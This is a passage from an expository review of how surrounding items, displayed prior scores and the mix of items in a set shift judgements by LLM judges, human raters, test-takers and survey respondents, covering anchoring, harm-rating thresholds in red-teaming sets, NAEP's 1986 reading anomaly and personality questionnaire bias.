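A judge may also see an earlier score for the item it is about to grade. Psychologists have found that a number people have just seen can shift their estimates, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The estimates were 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65. A difference of 55 in an irrelevant number moved the estimates by 20 percentage points, a weight of about 0.36.

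Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested for this effect with 20 texts of moderate to good quality, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers. Eight models graded them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also saw a statement that the text was a revision, the attempt number, and a prior score that the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. Of 192,000 attempted evaluations across all conditions, 185,271 produced a usable score.

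| Model | Change in average score | Change in share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Scores fell for all eight models, though the change for Llama 3.1 8B could easily be chance. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe this as a shift toward the displayed scores. But those scores were always below the pass mark, and usually below what the text would have earned in isolation. A judge that became stricter with work that had failed before would produce the same results. To distinguish between these explanations, the experiment needed some displayed scores that were higher than the scores given in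 isolation.

A smaller experiment, in which GPT-4.1 scored one summary, comes closer to separating them. The summary averaged 4.245 when the prompt showed no prior score, and 3.817 across four versions of the prompt that showed a prior score of 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. Those prior scores average 2.475, so the drop of 0.43 covers about 24% of the 1.77-point gap between 4.245 and 2.475. Among the four versions, the new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the prior score. Both figures would be explained if GPT-4.1 moved its score roughly a quarter of the way toward the one it was shown.

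When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores and the revision history, the size of the displayed number no longer affected its grades, so the model no longer seemed to move toward that number. But it still graded more harshly when the prompt contained this information, and the overall drop remained at 0.46.

In another test, on a piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the probability of the score starting with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whichever prior score the prompt displayed, which they call a threshold-like response. But if almost every score started with a 4 and the average was 4.36, the model was giving decimals, and these could have varied with the displayed score without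 changing the first digit.

The best evidence of a pull toward the displayed value comes from data without numerical scores. A company had sorted messages into three classes by whether they complied with its rules. For each of 219 correctly classified messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong classes at random and showed it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier result. The model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, a net loss of 17 correct classifications, while its agreement with the displayed class rose by 16 messages. If the extra information had only made GPT-4.1 more error-prone, about half of the additional errors should have been in the other wrong class.

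GPT-4.1 also corrected fewer of the original system's mistakes when it saw the wrong class along with the message. Of 222 misclassified messages, it got 11.3% right, compared with 21.6% when it saw only the message.

Using an earlier score can be rational. Ordinarily, a low score suggests that another judge found a problem, and nothing in GPT-4.1's input showed that these scores were random. Still, a second opinion isn't independent if the judge can see the first.

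### Scored examples and common labels

Evaluators often give a judge a scored example to illustrate the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that when they added one example of a 4-point answer while scoring a financial adviser chatbot, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

They then tested five judges on a scale from 1 to 5, using 4,781 responses that people had scored. For each response, the prompt could include a reference answer to the same question, labelled with a score. When the label was between 1 and 4, the judges' scores tended to cluster around it, especially for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B. The researchers had generated the reference answers to match their labels, so an answer labelled 2 was also a poor answer, and the clustering could come from the label, the answer's quality or both. Attaching different labels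 to the same answer would show how much the number itself matters.

Low labels went with low scores. If the judges had mainly compared each response with the reference answer, a poor reference should have made the response look better. The threshold priming experiments did find this contrast effect with unlabelled passages, so perhaps a visible score is enough to turn contrast into assimilation. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this directly.

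A reference answer with a score of 5 changed 35 to 49% of the scores compared with a prompt that had no reference answer. It also generally brought the judges' rankings closer to the human scorers' rankings than the unlabelled prompt or the lower-scoring references did. This large change was mostly an improvement, which the flip rate alone would not show. The judges probably did better because they now had a good answer to compare with.

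How often each label appears among the examples in a prompt can also influence a model. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied few-shot prompts, which contain a handful of solved examples before the question. When most of the examples had the same label, GPT-3 became more likely to give that label to a new item, an effect they called majority-label bias. GPT-3 also favoured labels near the end of the prompt.

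This is assimilation toward the mix of labels in the examples, which makes some sense for a model trained to continue text. If four of five reviews in a prompt are positive, "positive" is a likely next label. This bias may even help if the examples have the same proportions as the items under test. GPT-3 is an old model without the training that later chat models receive, so the bias may be weaker in current judges. AMEL's results suggest that it may reverse, although those conversations contained earlier judgements instead of examples meant to teach the task.

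### A number on display and an average to work out

A judge can move toward a displayed number without any information about the other items, but to move toward the average it has to work that average out from the items or verdicts it has seen. These two effects can shift a score in opposite directions. Suppose the judge has given five replies the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and the next reply deserves a 6. A pull of a quarter toward the last score would raise it to 6.5, while a pull of a quarter toward the average, which is 4, would lower it to 5.5.

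In the anchoring experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the displayed score referred to the item itself and the judge saw no other items, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of the mix of items. Majority-label bias is more relevant, since the model can't learn which answer is most common from any single label. A prompt that states the set's average or range, as some prompts in BayesBench did, falls between these two cases because it displays numbers that depend on the other items.

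Showing a judge an answer's earlier score can carry the effect of the original batch into the next round. Suppose an answer would earn 4.4 alone but gets 3.6 in a batch because of the answers around it. The evaluator then has a judge regrade it in a fresh prompt that contains no other answers but shows the old score. If the judge moves a quarter of the way from 4.4 toward 3.6, it gives the answer 4.2, so part of the first batch's influence remains.

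## Harm ratings and refusals in red-teaming sets

Evaluators can score red-teaming results in several ways. They may rate the severity of each response, for instance from 0 for harmless to 10 for extremely dangerous. They may instead judge whether each attempt succeeded and report the share that did, called the attack success rate, or record whether the model refused. Refusals of harmless requests matter too, because a model that refuses to say where people who self-harm can find support fails to help the person who asked.

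A yes-or-no verdict on harm usually combines a severity rating with a cut-off. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy in which the judge identifies the category of harm a text touches on and its severity, and the policy defines which combinations are unsafe. For example, the remark that women have historically faced discrimination touches on violence and hate, but at low severity, so it counts as safe. If the other items in a set change how severe a text seems or where the judge puts the cut-off, the verdict on a borderline text can change.

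The share of harmful items varies widely between sets. All 1,000 prompts that Alloula and colleagues took from a public safety benchmark were unsafe requests. In three collections of social-media posts and comments that other researchers use, 11 to 38% of the texts are harmful. The share is presumably far lower in everyday chatbot traffic. Medicine has the same problem. *How one block of trials influences the next* points out that cancer may be present on 0.5% of the images in a breast screening programme but is much more common among the images that doctors refer for a second look.

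The mix of responses can also differ from the mix of prompts. If a model refuses nearly every prompt in a harmful set, the judge reads mostly harmless responses. So as developers make a model safer, harmful responses become rarer in the sets that judges score, even if the prompts stay the same.

### When threats and unethical proposals become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what people do in this situation. In the simplest experiment, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the others, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% between trials 200 and 350 and then stayed there. By the end, the second group called some dots blue that they had earlier said were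 not blue, while the first group's judgements hardly changed.

The researchers then replaced the dots with faces. They blended very threatening and unthreatening computer-generated faces into a series of 60, and 48 students each made 800 judgments of whether a face was a threat. When threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, students began to see milder faces as threats.

The experiment closest to harm rating used research proposals. Several hundred online raters first scored short proposals from 1 to 7 according to whether scientists should be allowed to carry them out. Levari and colleagues classed proposals averaging above 6 as ethical, above 4 and up to 6 as ambiguous, and the rest as unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves it. Then 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240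 proposals. The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for one group. For the second group, it fell after trial 96 and reached about 4% for the last 72 trials. The second group rejected ambiguous proposals more often in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, while the first group did not.

This is a contrast effect, because students judged the ambiguous proposals to be further from the average proposal as the average became more acceptable. The effect also worked in reverse. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

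Students who were warned that blue dots would become rarer still widened the category, and so did students told to answer consistently, even when the five most consistent could win $10. Compared with the effect when students had neither the instruction nor the prize, the fitted effect was somewhat smaller with both but larger with the instruction alone. Telling annotators to keep their standards fixed therefore seems a poor way to prevent the shift.

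### How far the finding extends

Other researchers have found the same shift, though it was not equally strong in everyone. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people counted milder symptoms as mental illness when clear symptoms were less common, but the effects were small. Devine, Neumann and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, found that older people shifted less than younger people in both colour and ethical judgements, perhaps partly because the older people tended to repeat their previous response.

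Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is universal. They cite experiments in which it appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's. This may overstate the difference, because the study on men, judging by its title, found that the prevalence of muscular bodies did bias judgements. They also describe later work by Levari that supports range-frequency theory. When he made clear examples rarer but extended their range, so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared. This fits the theory's prediction that a single shocking reply makes moderately harmful ones look milder.

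Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, had people judge dots online with and without feedback after each answer. Of the first 200 dots, 50% came from the blue half of the range, and of the next 400, 10% did. Without feedback, people called more dots blue once blue dots were rare, as in the original experiment, but with feedback they called fewer dots blue. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same, so the change was in their threshold for saying "blue".

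Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "no" more often and compensate by saying "yes" to more doubtful dots, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and say "yes" to fewer. When most dots are purple, calling a doubtful dot "not blue" moves it toward the average of the set, so feedback turned contrast into something like assimilation. A team of harm annotators whose supervisor corrects every label might drift in the opposite direction from a team whose labels are never corrected.

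Feedback can also affect later judgments made without it. In a second experiment, 48 people classified rounded and bumpy shapes. Those who started without feedback widened the category when its examples became rare. Those who first completed a block with feedback did not widen it in the later block without feedback. The order of training and real work could therefore affect annotators' labels, even if the items are identical.

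No one seems to have directly replicated Levari's experiments on a large language model. Albrecht and Spektor tested a tiny neural network with a short-term memory. They trained it on 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, labelled mostly by whether they were above or below 0.5. High numbers became rare halfway through. When they tested the network on a set with few high numbers, it correctly labelled all of the low ones but only 61% of the high ones. This bias toward the common category is the opposite of what Levari found in student participants.

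Albrecht and Spektor call the test comparable to the human experiments because it gave the network no feedback. But training had supplied a label for every number, which is a form of feedback, and Lyu's second experiment suggests that such feedback can carry over. In any case, results from a network this small are weak evidence about how an LLM judge would rate harmful replies.

### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

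The most relevant experiment on language models varied the share of harmful sentences in a list. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave models numbered lists that mixed harmless sentences with ones from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The models had to return the numbers of the harmful sentences. Harmful text made up 5, 10, 25 or 50% of a list, and the lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, or roughly 20 to 200 sentences at about 30 tokens each. Each setting had 128 random lists. The models were Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they also judged the same sentences one at a time.

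As the share of harmful sentences rose, the models found a larger proportion of them (higher recall). The share of all sentences that they flagged, which Ghorbanpour and Fraser call predicted prevalence, also rose.

The share of sentences flagged as hateful would rise with the true share even if the other sentences in a set had no influence. When Llama judged sentences from the hate-speech collection one at a time, it flagged 89% of the hateful ones and 71% of all sentences, though only 38% were hateful, so it must have flagged about 60% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 61% of the sentences in a set that is 5% hateful and 75% in one that is 50% hateful. When it judged sentences in lists, however, the flagged share followed the true share much more closely.

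The rise in recall is better evidence that the rest of the list influences each judgment, because adding hateful sentences would not make a model more likely to catch each one if it judged them independently. The models also became worse at recognising harmless sentences when the harmful share was high, so they seem to have lowered their threshold for calling a sentence harmful rather than just become better at detecting harm.

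Harmful sentences were more likely to pass as harmless in a mostly harmless list, and harmless sentences were more likely to be flagged in a list with many harmful ones. This resembles assimilation and is the opposite of the effect in Levari's experiments, where people became more likely to see something as a threat when threats became rare.

Recall was lower in lists than for single sentences, whatever the share of harmful sentences, so the presence of other sentences mattered apart from their average. Recall also fell when the researchers added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, but this made the list longer as well as milder. In lists of 1,500 tokens, the models found harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning. Matter and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported that language models labelled violent speech less often in larger batches. That may be the same dilution,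 but results on batch size alone are weak evidence about the effect of the mix.

The lists were also artificial, since their sentences were unrelated, and the models were small and are now old. A current flagship model might lose track of far fewer sentences.

### Why detection differs from rating severity

In a detection task, a judge can have good reason to use the share of harmful items. If some sentences have hidden labels and the judge has to guess them, the odds that a sentence is harmful are

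odds of harm = likelihood ratio × share / (1 − share),

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often such wording occurs in harmful sentences than in harmless ones. For wording that is three times as common in harmful sentences, the probability of harm is 14% in a list where 5% are harmful, 50% where a quarter are, and 75% where half are. A judge trying to make as few mistakes as possible should leave the sentence out in the first case and flag it in the last.

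Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model can tell from the list roughly how many sentences are harmful, but not which ones. A model can also leave out a doubtful sentence without judging it, because the task asks for a list of numbers and the instructions for toxic comments are to output nothing if unsure.

A judge rating severity must give every response a number. If the judge can read each response in full and the rubric defines each level, nine dangerous responses elsewhere in the set are little evidence of how dangerous the tenth is. But the judge may compare the tenth with them, which tends to produce contrast, pushing its rating away from theirs. The rise in recall therefore doesn't show that severity ratings will also rise with a set's average severity.

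Stating the share of AI-written texts in the prompt can also move a model's threshold for detecting them. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied this in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the models shifted their judgements by only 6 to 51% as much as they should have given the stated share. After post-training, models in five of six families gave the share too much weight, by an amount that depended on the wording. Just including a sentence about the share also moved the threshold, but it had much less effect on the models' ability to tell AI-written and human-written text apart.

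These results concern authorship and not harm, and Llama-3.3-70B ignored the stated share altogether when it screened studies in batches.

### Safety judges that keep to their own standard

Alloula and colleagues provide contrary evidence from tests of 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on whether requests were safe. In one experiment, they added explanations of unfamiliar words. For 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events after July 2024, the right explanation raised the average F1 score, which combines recall and precision, by 0.06. For 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, it did not consistently improve scores. Explanations from other prompts hardly changed the scores in either set.

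The judges also tended to apply their own standard of safety. When the policy was changed, for instance to count every mention of sexual content as unsafe and every mention of self-harm as safe, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on the multilingual prompts, though they should have changed more than 15%. When they were asked to choose class 1 or class 2, with the same definitions but no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many. The word "unsafe" seems to make the judges use a standard learned in training, which instructions can't easily override.

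If that standard is firm, neighbouring responses may not move it much either, as the Bayesian account would predict. The result also suggests that the mix of items matters less when a judge labels responses "safe" or "unsafe" than when it rates them on a scale invented for one evaluation.

But the study added explanations, not other items to judge, so it did not test the effect of the mix of items. F1 scores can also stay stable while many verdicts change, if the changes cancel out. Alloula and colleagues say that judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the multilingual prompts, so nearly 30% could have changed. Those verdicts are not obviously more stable than the harm judgements of Xie and Alanwar's models, which changed with the batch even though the definition of harm stayed the same.

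### How a moved threshold changes the attack success rate

In this invented example, an evaluator sends the same 200 harmful prompts to an old and a new version of a chatbot. An attempt succeeds if the response has a severity of 5 or more. When the judge sees each response alone, it gives these ratings:

| Severity | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 60 | 150 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |
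| 6 to 10 | 90 | 20 |

The attack success rate is 60% for the old version and 15% for the new one. The evaluator then has the judge score each version's responses as a separate set. Under contrast, a response near the cut-off looks more harmful among the new version's mostly harmless responses and less harmful among the old version's mostly harmful ones. If that moves the cut-off by one level, the new version's 4s count as successes and the old version's 5s no longer do. Under assimilation, the old version's 4s would count and the new version's 5s would not.

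| How the judge scores | Old version | New version | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| In sets, with contrast | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| In sets, with assimilation | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

With contrast, more than half of the improvement disappears, although the responses are the same. Levari and colleagues similarly warned that organisations may fail to recognise their own success at reducing a problem. With assimilation, the developer would overstate its progress.

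The one-level shift is an assumption, and a real judge would probably not shift its rating of every borderline response. But chutapp's experiments suggest that borderline responses are the most open to influence. If a model either refuses outright or complies completely, few of its responses lie near the cut-off, so the rate should hardly change.

Refusal rates can shift in the same way, because a judge has to decide whether a vague answer full of warnings counts as a refusal. The judge may see it as help when the other answers are flat refusals, but as a refusal when they are complete. The tested model's behaviour may also change if the evaluator sends several requests in one conversation. Someone who asks where to find resources on self-harm may seem more suspicious after three dangerous requests, or their question may seem innocent by comparison. More caution could be sensible in a real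 conversation, since earlier requests are evidence about the person asking. In a test, it would make the refusal of a harmless request depend on which requests the evaluator put before it.

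## How surrounding questions change a test-taker's answers

The other items in a set can also change what a model answers, even if a judge scores each answer alone. Exam writers have worried about this for decades because they reuse questions from year to year and need each question's difficulty to stay the same.

### Position and neighbours in exams

A question near the end of an exam can become harder because people are tired, or easier because they have practised on similar questions. Under a strict time limit, the order matters even if nobody tires or learns anything. If the hardest questions come first, slow readers may never reach the easy ones, and they would get more marks if the order were reversed.

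Exam boards can give students the same questions in different orders to stop them copying from each other, but they need to know how this might affect scores. *The Effects of Item Rearrangement on Test Performance* (Dorans and Leary, 1982) reviewed the research on this. A later review, *Implications for Altering the Context in Which Test Items Appear* (Leary and Dorans, 1985), sorted the studies into three periods and argued that much of the research had followed the practical concerns of its time. One such concern was how to compare scores from different versions of a test. *The Effect of the Position of an Item Within a Test* (Dorans and Kingston, 1982) studied the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. It advised that if a type of question is sensitive to its context within the test, questions used to link an old and a new version should have the same position in both.

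Related questions can also depend on each other. Suppose that pupils of a certain ability have a 60% chance of answering each of two questions about a text correctly. If the questions are independent, 36% of these pupils get both right. If both questions require understanding the same difficult sentence, the pupils who understand it may get both right and the rest neither, so that 60% get both right. The difficulty of each question and the average score are unchanged, but the examiner learns almost nothing new from the second question. If one question gives away the answer to another, however, the other becomes easier.

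Item response theory, the usual statistical model of test scores, assumes that a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on their ability and on fixed properties of the question, such as its difficulty, and not on the surrounding questions. The statisticians behind the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a large American testing programme, learned from an embarrassing set of results that this assumption does not hold. NAEP's *Context Effects* says that effects of position, neighbouring questions and timing "are certainly present in any application".

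### The fall in American reading scores in 1986

NAEP tests national samples of 9-, 13- and 17-year-olds. In 1986, reading scores seemed to have dropped steeply since 1984 among the youngest and oldest groups, while the 13-year-olds had improved slightly. Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, quotes NAEP's director as saying that if the drops were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Test publishers and state officials had seen no similar drops in their own results.

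In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, NAEP's staff ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). That left the changes NAEP had made to the assessment between the two years, but the existing data could not show how much these mattered.

A separate panel of experts noticed that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more questions about their background. As Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*, the panel thought such changes might have hurt weaker readers most, since the gap between low and high scorers had widened. It also suspected that the 1984 results were unusually high. Stricter graduation requirements may have led more weak students to drop out around then, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds still in school. One member, Jeanne Chall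 of Harvard, argued that the decline was real and pointed to changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics. The others replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain such a large drop in two years.

NAEP settled most of the matter in 1988 by giving the 1984 test to one sample of students and the 1986 test to another. Because both samples came from the same population in the same year, any large difference between their results had to come from the tests or the way NAEP gave them. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990). According to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), they concluded that reading had declined only slightly in all three age groups by 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different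 context. The researchers still did not fully understand the 1986 results, and NAEP left those results out of its report on long-term trends. According to Education Week (1990), that report showed 17-year-olds reading better in 1988 than in 1984. A real collapse in 1986 would therefore have had to reverse completely within two years.

The changes do not seem to have affected every age group the same way. The 13-year-olds' scores had risen slightly at first, but the later analysis found that their reading had also declined slightly. If both findings are right, the new design lowered the scores of the youngest and oldest groups and raised those of the 13-year-olds. NAEP's statisticians therefore describe the effect of context as a large random error in measuring small changes. Because the date, the timing and the surrounding questions all changed together, it is impossible to tell from this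 episode how much the surrounding questions contributed.

NAEP now keeps questions in fixed blocks that always appear together, and assumes that its difficulty estimates hold only in that arrangement. When it updated its long-term reading and maths tests in 2004, it ran the old and new versions side by side. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) reports that the results differed by a few points, although the new version also changed which students could get special accommodations. If an evaluator asks a model 100 questions in one conversation and later replaces half of them, the remaining 50 may likewise become easier or harder.

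### Opinions can move either way

Opinion polls are more useful than exams here, because a wrong exam answer doesn't show whether the person moved toward or away from their answers to the surrounding questions. Gallup polls in the 1990s asked Americans whether certain politicians were honest and trustworthy, and varied which of two politicians came first. David Moore compared the results in a 2002 article. The table shows the percentage who said yes.

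| Politician | Asked about first | Asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton (paired with Al Gore) | 50% | 57% |
| Al Gore (paired with Bill Clinton) | 68% | 60% |
| Newt Gingrich (paired with Bob Dole) | 41% | 33% |
| Bob Dole (paired with Newt Gingrich) | 60% | 64% |

Clinton's trust rating rose when people were asked about him after the more trusted Gore, and Gore's fell when he came after Clinton. This movement of ratings toward each other is called assimilation. Gingrich's rating fell when he came after the more trusted Dole, and Dole's rose slightly when he came after Gingrich. Their ratings moved apart, which is called contrast. The two pairs started with almost the same gap, 18 points and 19, so the size of the gap can't explain the different results.

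The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless proposed that people assimilate two things when they put them in the same category, and contrast them when they use one as a standard for judging the other. Clinton and Gore had run for office together, so people may have carried their impression of one over to the other. Gingrich and Dole led the same party in different houses of Congress, and it is harder to say in advance why people would see them as rivals rather than as a team. The theory is plausible, but it seems to explain such results better than it predicts them.

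### Several problems in one prompt

Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, ran a version of the exam experiment on 34 language models, using seven sets of maths, science and programming problems. They joined consecutive problems into one prompt, from two at a time for the hardest sets to twelve for the easiest, and told the model to answer them one by one. Each problem appeared once in every position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some models on primary-school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH500) and a competition for strong school pupils (AIME24). The figures for joined problems are averages over several prompt lengths.

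| Model | GSM8K, alone | GSM8K, joined | MATH500, alone | MATH500, joined | AIME24, alone | AIME24, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 81.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 | 93.1 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 73.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2 | 91.3 | 97.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 89.5 | 89.1 | 93.0 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 16.5 |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy hardly changed on the easy problems but fell 29 points on the competition problems. If every score had moved toward the set's average by the same proportion, that average would have stayed the same. It fell, so the main effect is lost accuracy.

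The errors support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 often worked on the first problem and skipped others. Skipped problems and reasoning mistakes accounted for 42% of its loss on AIME24. A smaller model, Light-R1-7B, more often repeated itself endlessly or reached its output limit, which together accounted for 49% of its loss. The output limit can't be the whole explanation, because raising it from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference in the tests where Pan and colleagues tried it.

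Models did best on the problems that came first. They also did better when the problems in a prompt ran from easy to hard than from hard to easy. Both orders contain the same problems, so their average difficulty cannot have caused this difference. Pan and colleagues think that a hard problem at the start leads a model into long, redundant reasoning that interferes with the rest. The models that did well with several problems in one prompt tended to spend fewer tokens on the first one.

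This competition for effort could easily be mistaken for assimilation. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time when it sees it alone, 55% of the time among easy problems and 35% of the time among hard ones. Its success rate is higher in the set with the higher average, as assimilation predicts. But a pull toward the easy set's average should have raised the rate above 60%, and it fell to 55%. An evaluator who didn't test the problem alone would miss this drop. These figures are invented, because Pan and colleagues did not vary how hard the neighbouring problems were.

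Putting several problems in one prompt can also change which model scores higher. On MATH500, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat o4-mini by 7 points when each prompt held one problem and trailed it by 12 when each held several. Among the small models, those trained to reason briefly lost less accuracy. One of them, Efficient-R1-7B, scored 5 points below R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 with one problem per prompt and 17 points above it with nine. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current flagship models may well lose much less.

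### Right or wrong leaves no room to move

A judge who thinks an essay deserves an 8 can give it a 7 because the other essays averaged 5. A model solving a maths problem can't move its score toward a test average of 70% in the same way, because each answer earns either 1 or 0.

The other problems in the prompt can still change the model's chance of answering correctly, and an evaluator can estimate that chance by running the same prompt many times. The chances for different problems could move toward the set's average. For example, a hint in an easy problem might help with a hard one, while a long prompt might cause the model to make more mistakes on problems it would normally solve. The assimilation formula might then describe the results reasonably well, even though the model would not have estimated an average or adjusted anything toward it.

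Guessing produces a similar pattern. Suppose a long prompt makes a model guess on a fifth of its multiple-choice questions, each with four options. A question it always answers correctly when asked alone falls from 100% to 85%, and one it always gets wrong rises from 0% to 5%. Both move toward 25%, the success rate of pure guessing, whatever the test's average is.

Yes-or-no opinion questions are similar, since nobody in the Gallup polls could call Gore slightly less honest, yet the order of the questions changed how many people said yes. A person answering an opinion question may have a graded impression that an earlier question can shift, and answer yes if it passes some threshold. A model's confidence in a sum may also be graded, but lower confidence does not bring its answer closer to those of the neighbouring sums.

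### Personality scores near the midpoint

Questionnaires let respondents choose a point on a scale. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) found that models' personality scores clustered in the middle, but not because the many items had pulled each model's answers together.

They gave 56 models a questionnaire with 300 items on five personality traits and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Between 40 and 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, this makes it possible to separate the trait from a habit of choosing high or low numbers:

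trait = 3 + (average answer to normal items − average answer to reversed items) / 2

response bias = (average answer to normal items + average answer to reversed items) / 2 − 3

A very anxious person who answers 5 to the normal items and 1 to the reversed ones gets a trait score of 5 and a bias of 0. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

People who agreed more with the normal items tended to agree less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81, so a model that gave high numbers to one kind of item tended to give them to the other. Under the study's statistical model, response bias accounts for a share of the differences between respondents equal to (1 + correlation) / 2, which is 81 to 90% for the models and 9 to 16% for the people. Leaving out the five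 models that gave the same number to every item lowers the models' figures only to about 78 to 87%.

The models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint for all five traits. Each prompt contained only one item, so the other items can't have caused this. The clustering also doesn't show that the models tended to choose the middle of the scale. A model that always answers 5 gets the same trait score of 3 as one that always answers 3, because the 5s on normal and reversed items cancel out. Even a real tendency to answer 3 would pull scores toward the scale's midpoint, regardless of the average of the model's other answers.

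The mix of items does affect the final score, though. Researchers usually flip the answers to reversed items and then average everything, which gives

reported score = trait + (1 − 2 × share of reversed items) × response bias.

A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on a questionnaire without reversed items, 3.5 if a quarter are reversed, 3 if half are and 2 if all are. An evaluator could therefore make it look neurotic or calm by choosing how many items to reverse, even though its answers stay the same. Meyer and colleagues found that normal and reversed items produced different profiles in this way even for leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. The ten proprietary models they tested were less biased than the open ones, averaging 0.23 against 0.48 on an index where the average human scored 0.09.

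### Showing the whole questionnaire

Meyer and colleagues also ran versions of the test in which the model could see the preceding items. Across 29 personality and risk questionnaires and tasks, the models had seemed consistent on those with few reversed items and inconsistent on the balanced ones. This pattern held in all ten versions, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95, so seeing the earlier items did not make the models answer as if they had a stable trait. It may still have changed individual answers, which this comparison between questionnaires does not measure.

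Other research suggests that surrounding questions can change a model's answers. In *Large Language Models Display Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Big Five Personality Surveys* (2024), Salecha and colleagues varied how many personality questions a model saw at once. With more questions, models described themselves as more extraverted and less neurotic, and GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. The researchers suggest that a model can infer from several questions that someone is testing its personality, and then gives the answers people find attractive. Randomising the question order did not remove the shift.

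The other items cause this large effect, but a shift toward attractive answers need not move toward the questionnaire's midpoint or average. This shift also differs from the response bias in Meyer's study, which ran toward high numbers in some models and low numbers in others. The election survey experiment by Kreutner and colleagues did not vary the average of the surrounding questions either. A direct test would place the same question once among statements the model strongly agrees with and once among statements it strongly disagrees with, while keeping the number of questions and the survey's apparent purpose constant.

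## Statistical methods that move scores toward the average

An item's reported score can depend on the other items in the set even if the models' answers and the judges' verdicts stay the same. Analysts select items, adjust noisy scores and convert scores to other scales, and each of these steps can make an item's score depend on the set's average.

### Measuring the worst items again

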